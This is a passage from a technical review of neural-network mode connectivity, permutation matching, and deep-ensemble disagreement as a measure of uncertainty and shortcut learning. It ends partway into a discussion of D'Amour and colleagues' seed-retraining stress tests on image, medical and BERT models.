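Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the arbitrary order of the units accounts for all the barriers between networks trained by SGD. If they are right, any two such networks can be linearly connected by reordering the units of one of them. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes how to test this by finding an order for the second network's units that leaves its function unchanged, then checking whether the barrier has gone.

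Finding the best order is intractable in general, so researchers use approximations. One is activation matching, which Lubana and colleagues took from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa. It runs both networks on the same inputs and records how each unit in a layer responds. It then pairs the units whose responses are most alike, reorders the second network's units to match, and moves on to the next layer.

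Ainsworth and colleagues developed three methods for matching two networks by reordering their units. Using these methods, they joined large ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10 with no loss barrier, in seconds to minutes. Without matching, the path between such networks crosses a region of high loss. They could not remove the barrier for thinner networks. They suspect that permutations are only part of the explanation, and that the signals in two trained networks may be related by more general linear transformations. A barrier that remains after matching is also hard to interpret, because the method may have missed a better order.

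*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in networks with invertible weight matrices and no activation functions, the parameter settings with zero loss can form separate regions, and reordering the hidden units is enough to join them. These networks are much simpler than the ones in most ensembles.

Matching two networks is also easier than matching a whole ensemble. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence supports connections only between pairs. The neuron order that connects network B to A may differ from the one that connects it to C. To share one valley, each member of an ensemble would need a single order that connects it to all the others. In experiments with three networks, the barriers shrank as the networks got wider, so this may be possible in some conditions.

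*Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a related weakness in the version of Git Re-Basin for more than two networks. At each step, that version aligns one network with the average of the others, but the average may have a high loss. Merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results, avoids the problem but takes more computation.

Even if matching removed every barrier, the networks could still rely on different cues. Suppose the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained on inputs $x = y(1, 1)$, so each coordinate equals the label $y$. The weights $(1, 0)$ use only the first cue and $(0, 1)$ only the second. Every blend $(1-t, t)$ gives the same output on the training data, so there is no barrier between them. On the input $(1, -1)$, where the cues conflict, the first model outputs 1 and the second −1. The presence or absence of a barrier therefore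 doesn't show whether two networks use the same cues, since the ReLU network has a barrier without any difference in function.

### Barriers between networks that use different cues

Barriers may still be informative in ordinary deep networks. Lubana and colleagues built networks that relied on different cues and looked for low-loss paths between them. They define a network as invariant to a change in the input, such as a new background, if the change doesn't increase its loss. Two networks use the same cues, or are "mechanistically similar", if they are invariant to the same changes. This definition extends the logic of the swap test to pairs of networks.

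In one dataset, each CIFAR-10 photograph contained a small box whose position gave away the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes ignored it. When the team moved the boxes at random, the first group's accuracy dropped sharply and the second group's stayed the same. The straight path between a network from each group crossed a barrier, even after activation matching. But the team could easily find a quadratic path with no barrier:

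$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{12} + t^2\,\theta_2.$$

The middle setting $\theta_{12}$ bends the path, and the team trained it to keep the loss low all the way along.

A curved low-loss path can join solutions that use different cues, as it did for colour and orientation in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment. Lubana and colleagues cite a theorem by Şimşek and colleagues for networks with certain smooth activation functions. If each layer has at least one more unit than it needs to fit the data, a continuous path of zero loss joins any two solutions that fit the data perfectly. The theorem applies whatever cues the solutions use, so we can't infer those cues from a curved connection. Fort and colleagues likewise built a low-loss path between two independent runs and found that the predictions changed along it while accuracy stayed nearly constant.

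Straight paths are more promising. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must rely on different cues if no reordering of their hidden units makes them linearly connected. They also analyse networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units that fit the training data perfectly. The straight path between two such networks keeps zero loss only if, for each training example, the same hidden units are active in both. The researchers argue that this can't happen when one network uses a simple cue and the other a more complex one, because their units switch on for different shares of the inputs.

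That argument supports the converse of the conjecture. It shows that networks relying on cues of different complexity have a barrier between them, but a barrier might also separate networks that rely on the same cue. Lubana and colleagues found some evidence against that possibility: networks that used the same cue had similar patterns of active units. If the converse held for deep networks, the barrier-free connections between large ResNets would suggest that those networks relied on cues of similar complexity. However, extending the result to ResNets is quite speculative because it was shown for networks with one hidden layer.

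Fine-tuning experiments also support a link between barriers and cues. Lubana and colleagues took networks that had learned the box and trained them for another 100 epochs on photographs without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the networks usually remained linearly connected to their starting point and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks became invariant to the box. When the box had matched the label in every original training image, a barrier appeared even at small learning rates, probably because the networks had learned nothing else they could reuse.

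The team then tried to change which cue the network used by penalising fine-tuned weights that had no barrier between them and the original ones. A second penalty pushed the network to represent images with and without the box in the same way. The table gives accuracies, averaged over three seeds, for a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes. Its original training set had boxes in 60% of the images. For the last column, the team replaced the photograph but kept the box, so a high score means that the network still relies on the box.

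| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box moved at random | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| With both penalties | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

The columns after the first show that ordinary fine-tuning left the network dependent on the box, while the penalties almost eliminated that dependence. From the first column alone, all three methods would seem to have worked equally well.

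The barrier penalty's contribution to this result depended on the dataset. Without it, the CIFAR-10 network scored 24.4% when the photograph was replaced, so the other penalty accounted for most of the effect. On a version of CIFAR-100 with coloured boxes, removing the barrier penalty raised the score from 14.6% to 81.6%, and the network still followed the box.

The networks in each of these pairs differ in more than their seeds, because one was trained on data that the other was not. The experiments therefore show that a change of cue can create a barrier, but not that different cues cause the barriers between ordinary ensemble members.

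### A shared path through training

Two networks can also follow a similar course through training even if their weights are far apart. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared networks by their predictions rather than their weights. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, weight penalty, augmentation and seed. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, for a total of 151,407 checkpoints.

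They represented each checkpoint by its probabilities for all 50,000 training images. The distance between checkpoints $u$ and $v$ was

$$d_B(u, v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)},$$

where $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that $u$ gives to class $c$ for image $n$. The distance is zero when the predictions are identical. Between "ignorance", which gives all ten classes equal probability, and the true labels, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 10$, or about 1.15.

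These predictions could vary in 450,000 dimensions, but a three-dimensional map preserved 76% of the structure in the distances between checkpoints. For predictions on the test images, three dimensions preserved 63%. To compare paths fairly, the team matched networks by how far they had progressed towards the true labels, because some learn faster than others. Architecture affected the paths most, followed by the optimizer. Networks that differed only in their starting weights followed very similar paths, and a large ResNet followed nearly the same path as a small one but progressed faster.

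Mao and colleagues found no comparable pattern in the weights. When they tried to describe the weights of runs from different seeds using a few directions, the share of variation those directions explained fell in proportion to the number of seeds. Each new seed moved the weights in a new direction, even though the predictions followed the same path.

Networks may follow a common path partly because they all start training by giving every class about the same probability. But networks that had first learned random labels, and so started elsewhere, soon joined the same path. Mao and colleagues think the structure of the data also matters, and that networks learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. This agrees with the shared learning order Hacohen and colleagues found.

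The shared path is consistent with the disagreement that Fort and colleagues measured. The map's main dimension tracks how close a network is to the true labels, so much of what it captures is the difference between untrained and trained networks. Two networks trained from different seeds can follow nearly the same path and still label a few percent of the test images differently. However, Mao and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture predict similarly on test data. Fully connected networks, for example, all made the same kinds of mistakes.

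Similar predictions on CIFAR-10 are only indirect evidence that networks use the same cues. The perfect colour and shape classifiers described above would make the same predictions unless the comparison included images in which colour and shape conflict.

### Measuring barriers and cues on the same networks

An experiment could separate these explanations by measuring barriers and cue reliance in the same networks. Experimenters would train many networks on a dataset in which either of two cues predicts the label, varying only the seed. For each pair of networks, they would measure the barrier before and after matching the hidden units, along with the pair's disagreement on ordinary test images. They would then run the swap test on each network to find which cue it used.

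If separate modes correspond to different features, two networks that still have a large loss barrier between them after their units are matched should use different cues, and two without a large barrier should use the same cue. If the barriers reflect only the order of the units and minor differences in the functions the networks compute, the swap results should be unrelated to barrier size.

The experiment would be more informative if the cues were about equally easy to learn. If one were much easier, networks from all the seeds would probably rely on it, leaving no variation in cue reliance to compare with the barriers. The experiment would also need some pairs of networks known to use different cues, like those of Lubana and colleagues, to check that the matching method leaves a barrier between them.

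Researchers have already carried out parts of this experiment. Fort and colleagues varied the seed and measured weights and predictions, but did not test individual cues. Lubana and colleagues measured barriers and cue reliance on the same networks, but their main comparisons also varied the training data. They also cite Juneja and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT that were not linearly connected relied on different properties of the text.

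## What disagreement between seeds measures and what it misses

The spread of an ensemble's predictions measures how much the result of one training procedure depends on chance. That spread can be far smaller than the range of predictions consistent with the training data, and in simple cases the difference can be calculated.

### Scoring disagreement

The simplest score counts pairs. If $f_m(x)$ is the label that member $m$ gives to input $x$, the pairwise disagreement among $M$ members is

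$$D(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x) \ne f_j(x)\big].$$

When three of five members answer 1 and two answer 2, six of the ten pairs differ, so $D$ is 0.6.

Mutual information uses the members' probabilities instead of their labels. Besides the divergence form given earlier, it can be written as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

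$$I(x) = H\big(p_E(y \mid x)\big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x)\big).$$

If the same five members are all certain of their answers, $I$ is about 0.67 nats, close to the two-label maximum of 0.69. If all five instead give each label a probability of one half, the averaged prediction is maximally uncertain, but $I$ is zero. The usual decomposition then counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, as if it came from noise in the data.

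Gillis and Trappenberg compare mutual information with measures based on the divergence between pairs of members. They also separate the method that produces an ensemble from the measure that summarises it. That distinction matters here because any measure of divergence is zero when the members make identical predictions, so a better measure can't detect differences that training didn't produce.

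### Variation within and between pipelines

Let $f_{t,s}(x)$ be the output of a network trained with pipeline $t$ and seed $s$. If both vary at random, the law of total variance splits the variance of the output into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(f \mid t)\big]}_{\text{between seeds}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}_s[f \mid t]\big)}_{\text{between pipelines}}.$$

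A deep ensemble estimates only the variance between seeds within the one pipeline its engineers used. Adding members makes that estimate more precise but does not measure the variance between pipelines.

Suppose half of all reasonable pipelines produce networks that classify by colour 99% of the time, and the other half produce networks that classify by shape 99% of the time. On a red square, let $f$ be 1 if a network follows colour and 0 if it follows shape. The variance of $f$ between seeds within a pipeline is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, and the variance between pipelines is $0.49^2 = 0.2401$. The total is 0.25, so an ensemble built from any one of these pipelines would capture about 4% of the total variance.

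The number depends on which pipelines count as reasonable, and there is no natural list of them. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) avoid this problem by varying only the training set, drawing each new one from the same source. They generated 20 datasets from a known curve and trained ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset varied less than all 200 did. They conclude that deep ensembles capture only "procedural" uncertainty, the part due to seeds.

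New data from the same source wouldn't expose a shared shortcut. Every new sample of the colour-and-shape images would contain only red circles, green squares and blue triangles, so networks trained on it would probably learn colour again. Their shared reliance on colour would be a bias, an error in the average prediction, which no measure of spread around that average can detect.

In the curve experiment, for example, one region of the true curve was hard to learn, and regularization kept the networks from fitting it. Their disagreement there stayed low even though their predictions were clearly wrong. Each network also predicted how noisy the data were. The data in that region had almost no noise, but the networks' estimates were too high because they in effect included the prediction error.

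### How often five seeds agree

If colour and shape are equally plausible, two predictors drawn at random disagree on half of the cue-conflict inputs on average. More exactly, half of such pairs share a cue and agree on every conflict, while the other half disagree on every conflict. If each seed instead picks colour with probability $q$, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = 2q(1-q).$$

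If each member independently uses colour with probability $q$ and otherwise uses shape, all five members of an ensemble use colour with probability $q^5$. An ensemble needs $\log 0.05 / \log q$ members, rounded up, to have at least a 95% chance of including one that uses shape.

| Chance that a seed picks colour | Expected disagreement on conflicts | Chance that all five pick colour | Members needed |
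|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 80% | 32% | 33% | 14 |
| 90% | 18% | 59% | 29 |
| 99% | 2% | 95% | 299 |

If each network has a 99% chance of learning the shortcut, the expected disagreement of 2% is an average over ensembles that behave very differently. About 95% of five-member ensembles never disagree on a conflict. Nearly all of the rest contain one network that uses shape and differs from the other four on every conflict, so 40% of the pairs disagree each time. Training fixes which cue each network uses, so testing the same five networks on more images can't substitute for training more networks.

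Five matching seeds are also weak evidence about $q$. If each seed had only a 55% chance of producing a colour network, all five would still do so about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, five colour networks therefore rule out only pipelines that produce shape networks more than about 45% of the time.

These figures assume that every network follows one cue completely. Real networks often mix cues and make ordinary mistakes, so an ensemble's members will usually disagree on some inputs where the cues conflict, even when they all rely mainly on colour. A reader could mistake this disagreement for evidence that the members learned different rules.

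### Four kinds of input

In the table's example, the training data contains red circles labelled 1 and green squares labelled 2, with colour as the shortcut and shape as the intended feature. Ensemble members that share the colour shortcut can agree on a red square but still disagree on a grey one. The table compares these two cases with the others.

| Input | Example | Members that all use colour | What the cues imply |
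|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | Red circle | All answer 1 | 1 by either cue |
| Cues conflict | Red square | All answer 1 | 1 by colour, 2 by shape |
| Shortcut missing | Grey square | May scatter | 2 by shape, nothing by colour |
| Both missing | Grey star | May scatter | Nothing by either cue |

Disagreement on the grey star is appropriate, since neither colour nor shape gives an answer. It is also useful on the grey square, because it shows that the members can't classify reliably without colour. But it gives no warning on the red square. On a real task this may be the most harmful case, because the prediction looks as secure as the one for the red circle.

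Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, measured disagreement in ensembles trained on images with a deliberate shortcut. They grouped the handwritten digits 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 into three classes and trained small convolutional networks on 10,000 images. In one version, the whole image was red, green or blue according to its class, and in another, only one pixel in the top left corner was coloured. The shortcut appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and the rest were black and white. Each ensemble had three members, and the team repeated every experiment three times.

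The main test used uncoloured zeros, a digit that none of the networks had seen, so both cues were missing. After training with a strong colour shortcut, the members were almost fully confident but gave conflicting answers, so mutual information was close to its maximum. Networks trained without a shortcut showed a much wider range of confidence and disagreement. The one-pixel shortcut had a similar but weaker effect, and when every training image contained the pixel, the members began to agree again later in training.

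The disagreement is hard to interpret because the charts cover only the 20% of test images with the least confident predictions. Three members guessing independently among three classes would all give different answers on 22% of images, so the charts alone would be consistent with random guessing. However, Wimmer and colleagues state that, with a perfect colour shortcut, the members all gave different answers on virtually all the test images. A network may also not treat a white digit as colourless, because white is an equal mixture of red, green and blue. Small differences in how members weight the three colours could then produce confident but conflicting answers.

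The team also tested uncoloured digits from the familiar classes, where only the shortcut was missing. Disagreement was generally lower, which suggests that the networks had learned something about the digits, but it remained high after training with a perfect colour shortcut. Accuracy on these images fell from 97% without a shortcut to 67% when 95% of the training images were coloured, and to 41% when all of them were, compared with 33% for guessing.

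With the pixel in every image, average accuracy was 68%, but the standard error over three runs was 11 percentage points. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 points, so some runs must have learned much more about the digits than others.

Wimmer and colleagues suggest that shortcuts encourage conflicting predictions, since at most one of several conflicting rules can be correct. But the results are just as compatible with every ensemble member having learned colour and disagreeing once colour was gone. None of the test images paired a digit with the wrong colour, so the experiments can't show whether the members would have agreed when digit and colour conflicted. Wimmer and colleagues concede that shortcut learning may cause no disagreement if all the members adopt the same shortcut rule.

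Testing an ensemble only on unfamiliar objects could therefore make it look well protected against shortcuts. Natural photo collections such as ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, probably mix all four kinds of input in unknown proportions.

### What determines the size of the spread

When members do scatter, the amount of scatter need not match how much the data leave open. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows this exactly for a linear model with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent on squared error changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs. In every other direction, each network keeps its random starting weights. If those have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance between seeds on an input $x$ is

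$$\mathrm{Var}_s\big[f(x)\big] = \alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that lies outside the directions found in the training data.

The formula applies to the earlier linear model with two cues, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained on inputs $y(1, 1)$. The conflict input $(1, -1)$ is orthogonal to the training direction and has squared length 2, so with $\alpha = 0.01$ the variance between seeds is 0.0002. The two single-cue models output 1 and −1 on this input, so if both are equally plausible, the variance should be 1. The ensemble would match that variance only with $\alpha$ at about 0.71, a value unrelated to the data.

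A larger $\alpha$ would make the spread too wide, so the spread isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, which makes sense only when the ensemble has a shared bias. In Young's experiments with 60 weights and 20 training examples, ensembles of 256 members followed the formula closely over a wide range of $\alpha$, but they matched the correct variance only when $\alpha$ happened to equal the spread of plausible weights.

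Young also proves that disagreement can vanish because every member learns to spread its probability across the possible labels. In this example, all the training inputs come from one region, where the two labels are equally likely and random. The ensemble is then asked to predict a label in another region, where a hidden bit determines the label with 10% noise. The training data contain no information about the bit, and the true mutual information between it and the label is 0.368 nats. For ensembles of eight small networks, the estimate based on disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 after 30,000 steps, because all the members had converged on the best available prediction, which gives both labels equal probability.

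The hedged prediction is correct, and the total uncertainty would properly warn a user who looked at it, but the uncertainty is wrongly attributed to noise. The theorem applies to networks trained on many versions of a problem, where the hidden bit varies between versions and hedging therefore improves the loss. If the networks are instead trained on a single set of matching colours and shapes, the training data contain no conflicts, and hedging does not improve the loss. The members of an ensemble can then all agree with full confidence, so neither their disagreement nor the total uncertainty would warn the user.

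Young's example does apply to shortcuts in another way. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but in the example more data from the training region never reduces it, while a few labels from the other region remove most of it. Similarly, one labelled red square would settle the label of a red square, which a million more red circles would not do. An engineer who responds to disagreement by collecting more of the same data may therefore gain nothing.

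### Does disagreement add to what single networks report?

A single network also expresses uncertainty when it spreads its probability over several labels. Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between members adds anything to this on unfamiliar data. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ over $C$ labels as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c)^2,$$

which is zero when all the probability is on one label. The ensemble's uncertainty then separates exactly into disagreement and the average uncertainty of its members:

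$$U(p_E) = \underbrace{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_{\theta_m}(c)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_{\theta_m})}_{\text{average single-model uncertainty}}.$$

The team trained ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared ordinary test images with shifted ones, which included separately collected photographs and copies with added blur, fog or noise. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as the usual account predicts, but individual networks were also less certain about them. Among images on which individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for ordinary and shifted images. Any difference was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

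If members extrapolated differently because the shifted images were unfamiliar, disagreement should have been higher at every level of single-model uncertainty. Abe and colleagues confirmed that exact Bayesian inference behaves this way in a model where they could compute it. They concluded that the members of a deep ensemble are not true samples from the range of models that fit the data.

Networks that have learned colour are usually confident about the red square and also agree on it. Both parts of the ensemble's uncertainty therefore fail on this input because the networks have learned colour.

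The result doesn't hold for every kind of shift. On the uncoloured zeros in Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, individual networks were confident but gave different predictions, so their disagreement revealed a problem that no single network's confidence did. The shifted images in Abe and colleagues' study still showed the familiar kinds of object, so most of them probably contained cues that the networks relied on.

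Abe and colleagues also explain what disagreement does reliably measure. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, so lower is better. Averaging the members' predictions improves it on each input by exactly the disagreement:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B(p_{\theta_m}, y) - B(p_E, y) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_{\theta_m}(c)\big].$$

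The disagreement between networks on an input equals the benefit of averaging their predictions on that input. In a comparison of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, the improvement from ensembling on each image and the improvement from widening the network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a separately collected set of photographs. Ensembles were also no more robust than single networks. Their accuracy on shifted data was almost exactly what one would expect from their accuracy on ordinary data, and combining different architectures did not change this.

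Disagreement can still help find errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles that replace slow engineering simulations. On a dataset of airflow around cars, the members generally disagreed more at the points where their predictions were less accurate. But the researchers caution that measuring disagreement doesn't involve comparing a new design with the training inputs, and that members with highly correlated solutions will give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. Each application needs its own test of whether the members disagree on an unfamiliar design.

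### Less disagreement in larger networks

Mutual information can fall without any change in the networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of different sizes, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. He averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups on photographs of house numbers. Larger groups disagreed less, and their disagreement was worse at separating house numbers from the kind of images the networks were trained on.

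Averages vary less than the things they average, so this is what one would expect. The total mutual information splits in the same way as the variance of a prediction:

$$I(\text{label};\,\text{network}) = I(\text{label};\,\text{group}) + I(\text{label};\,\text{network} \mid \text{group}).$$

As the groups grow, more of the disagreement lies inside them, where a comparison between groups can't detect it.

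Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average internally over many units that would disagree if they made separate predictions. He trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on handwritten digits and found that mutual information fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. He then looked for ten smaller networks inside a single very wide one by selecting different subsets of its weights. These smaller networks had almost as much mutual information as ten wide networks trained separately.

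That experiment shows that a wide network can be divided into parts that disagree. But the search rewarded the parts for being different, so it is less clear that ordinary training averages over such parts, and Kirsch doesn't claim to have proved that it does.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, had earlier varied both network size and the amount of training data. They expected disagreement to rise with network size, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, and to fall with more data. In ensembles of ten fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, disagreement did fall with more data, but it also fell as the networks got larger. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks with little data, where they expected it to be highest. Ensembles of a standard convolutional network showed part of the same pattern, since adding data increased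 disagreement when there were fewer than about a thousand training images.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement measures what the data leave undetermined. A wider network can compute every function that a narrower one of the same design can, because the extra units can have zero weight. Its set of near-optimal functions therefore can't be smaller. If disagreement falls as the network widens, the networks trained from different seeds must be covering that set less evenly or ending up in a part of it where the functions are more similar.

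Detecting unfamiliar images depends on the gap in disagreement between familiar and unfamiliar inputs rather than on the overall level, so lower disagreement did not always make detection harder. In Kirsch's digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, even though the average gap had shrunk. Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection on CIFAR-10 worked well for large networks with plenty of data, which is the usual situation in practice. It was worse than chance for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data, and they could not yet explain either failure.

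The collapse can be more severe in some architectures. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process data as connected points, such as sensors on a road network. On classification tasks, mutual information rarely exceeded 10% of its maximum, and the members agreed even on shifted data where their errors had grown, because they computed almost the same function despite having different weights. On one dataset, a Gaussian process model with much higher epistemic uncertainty also scored better on probabilistic predictions, which suggests that the ensemble's members agreed more than the data justified.

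## What retraining deployed pipelines from new seeds revealed

Most of the networks described so far were small or were trained on data that researchers had built for the purpose. D'Amour and colleagues, a team based mainly at Google, retrained production-grade systems, including two medical image classifiers, and changed little besides the seed. They found that the seed can change how such systems behave on unfamiliar data, but their results also show that much of the failure is common to every seed.

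### The protocol

The team produced between 10 and 100 versions of each system. They first confirmed that the versions scored almost equally on held-out data from the same source as the training data, so all of them could count as members of the near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^*$. Then they ran stress tests, some of which compared accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Other tests used data that differed from the training data in a known way, or changed one detail of an input and checked how the prediction changed.

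A spread in stress-test scores isn't enough to show that equivalent versions behave differently under stress. If the versions with slightly better ordinary scores also did better under stress, they were not really equivalent, so the team checked how well ordinary scores predicted stress-test scores. They also compared the spread in stress-test scores with the spread on ordinary data, and tested whether the stress-test spread came from consistent differences between versions or from luck on a small test set.

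### Fifty copies of one image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from different seeds on ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a much larger network, from a single checkpoint pretrained on about 300 million images. The BiT copies differed in their fine-tuning seed and in the rule for initializing any new weights.

One stress test, ImageNet-C, adds artificial damage to ImageNet's test photographs, and the results here are for the highest strength of damage. The other, ObjectNet, is the collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. The table gives the copies' mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

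| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied in accuracy about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and so did the BiT copies on images with altered contrast. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones, so an engineer could not have relied on it to pick the copies that handled pixelation best.

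But the average copy of ResNet-50 lost 56 points of accuracy on pixelated images, and the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4. With 50 copies, that means none could score more than about 17 points above the mean, so none scored above 37%. The seed affected the size of the loss, but every copy lost at least half its accuracy.

Averaging the copies helped less than one might expect, and the full ensemble of 50 never beat the best single copy on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues take this as a reason to select a good predictor from the near-optimal set instead of averaging over it. But finding the best copy requires labelled pixelated images, which someone with only the training data doesn't have.

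On ObjectNet the copies' scores were much closer together. To check whether this small spread was systematic, the team compared it with the spread expected if errors fell on the copies at random. The observed spread was larger than expected by chance for both ResNet-50 ($p = 0.002$) and BiT ($p < 0.001$), but about what chance would produce on ordinary photographs. The team treats these p-values as descriptive statistics, not as formal tests.

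### How often two copies give the same wrong answer

Copies with near-identical scores on ObjectNet could fail on the same photographs or on different ones. D'Amour and colleagues also report how often two copies gave different labels. That rate and the accuracies together put bounds on how often both copies gave the same wrong label.

Let $a$ be the mean accuracy and $D$ the average disagreement between pairs. Two copies give the same label on a share $1 - D$ of the images. On some of those images both copies are right, but on average that share cannot exceed $a$. Both must therefore be wrong in the same way on a share

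$$s \ge 1 - D - a$$

of the images. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, $D$ is 50.9% and $a$ is 25.9%, which gives at least 23.2%. For BiT, $D$ is 25.3% and $a$ is 52.0%, which gives at least 22.7%.

The same figures also give an upper limit. If exactly one copy is right about an image, the two copies disagree on it. Writing $r$ for the share that both get right, the share that only one gets right is $2(a - r)$, which can't exceed $D$. So $r$ is at least $a - D/2$, and

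$$s \le 1 - a - \tfrac{D}{2}.$$

The table applies both limits to ObjectNet and to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Copies and images | Mean accuracy | Pairs disagree | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 8% to 16% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 23% to 49% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 7% to 11% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 23% to 35% |

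Two ResNets would give the same wrong answer on about 0.5% of ObjectNet images if they erred independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over just the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The actual figure is at least 46 times higher. On at least 31% of the ObjectNet images that any one ResNet gets wrong, a typical second copy gives the same wrong label. For BiT, the figure is at least 47%. The shared checkpoint may explain BiT's higher figure, but BiT also differs from ResNet-50 in size and training data.

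Agreement between two ResNets was a less reliable sign of a correct answer on ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs. When two ResNets agreed, they were wrong between 10% and 19% of the time on ordinary photographs and at least 47% of the time on ObjectNet. Two BiT copies that agreed were wrong at least 30% of the time on ObjectNet.

Pairs of ResNets disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs from the 113 shared categories, and pairs of BiT copies disagreed on 9.4%. Both rates more than doubled on ObjectNet. An engineer tracking average disagreement would have noticed that something had changed, but agreement on a particular photograph would still have been a poor reason to trust the label.

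As with the shared errors on ImageNet, these limits don't show that the copies relied on the same cue.

### Retinas and skin

The team made 10 versions of each of the two medical classifiers by fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet. One classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. Its stress test used images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

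The versions' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, and small samples produce wider spreads. However, a statistical test suggested that sample size did not fully account for the difference (one-sided $p = 0.007$). D'Amour and colleagues also compared two versions' predicted risks with how often the disease was present. These two versions were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

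For the other classifier, which identifies skin conditions, the team compared accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very pale (I) to very dark (VI). Accuracy varied more between versions for some skin types than it did overall. To see whether small group sizes explained this, the team shuffled the skin-type labels and recalculated the spread. The variation for types II, III and V was consistent with chance (p = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42), and only type IV stood out (p = 0.03).

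D'Amour and colleagues rightly call the skin results exploratory. Four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time by chance alone.

Neither medical experiment provides much evidence about shared failure. The charts plot each version's deviation from the average of all ten, so they don't show any loss of accuracy that all ten share.

### Language models and gender

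For language, the team pretrained BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, from five seeds and fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times per task. This produced 100 predictors per task and let the team separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a woman and about a man, and took the difference:

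$$\Delta = \mathrm{sim}(\text{woman},\,\text{doctor}) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{man},\,\text{doctor}).$$

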